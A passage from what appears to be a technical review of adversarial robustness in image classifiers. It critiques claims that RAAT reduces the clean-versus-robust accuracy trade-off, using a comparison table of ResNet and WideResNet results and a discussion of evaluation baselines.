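A mixture runs two networks on every image, and its robust accuracy needs more careful testing than a single network's. Bai and colleagues make the standard network's output all-or-nothing, which removes its gradient, so they designed attacks to get around this. An adaptive attack reversed the apparent gain of MeanSparse, which is a reason to want independent evaluators to design such attacks for mixtures too.

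### Recent claims to have reduced the conflict

Wang and colleagues (2026) based a training method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), on their finding about images near the boundary. RAAT also encourages the network's output to change smoothly between two altered versions of an image. They describe the method as harmonising accuracy and robustness, but their main comparisons are only with other forms of adversarial training. Without a standard model as a baseline, these comparisons do not measure how much clean accuracy RAAT loses.

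The table adds standard accuracies from other sources: 93.02% for a ResNet-18 and 96.00% for a WideResNet-28-10, both from Bunzel's references, and 94.2% for a PreActResNet-18, from Xu and colleagues. RPAT is a competing method from 2025. Wang and colleagues built a version of RAAT on ReBAT, an earlier method. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracies are in per cent, and drops in accuracy are in percentage points.

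| Network | Training | Clean | Robust | Clean-accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 82.92 | 46.74 | 10.1 |
| ResNet-18 | RAAT | 83.69 | 47.94 | 9.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial training | 87.49 | 50.96 | 8.5 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | RAAT | 87.54 | 51.76 | 8.5 |
| PreActResNet-18 | RPAT, 2025 | 82.27 | 50.75 | 11.9 |
| PreActResNet-18 | RAAT built on ReBAT | 82.76 | 51.65 | 11.4 |

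RAAT improves both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training, but it recovers less than a tenth of the clean accuracy lost on the ResNet-18 and almost none on the WideResNet. The standard models used for reference come from different training recipes, which could easily shift these losses by a percentage point, more than RAAT does. Another baseline, Cons-AT, already had 83.42% clean and 47.72% robust accuracy on the ResNet-18, and RAAT's lead over it is no larger than the variation between training runs.

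Wang and colleagues rank methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy, which gives the two equal weight. On the PreActResNet-18, RAAT's average is 0.27 points higher than that of the best competitor, which has higher clean accuracy (84.06%) but lower robust accuracy (49.82%). Just changing β in TRADES from 1 to 3 raises the same average by 0.9 points, so a method can lead simply because its settings are closer to the best balance. Comparing each method over a range of settings would show whether one actually loses less clean accuracy for the same robustness.
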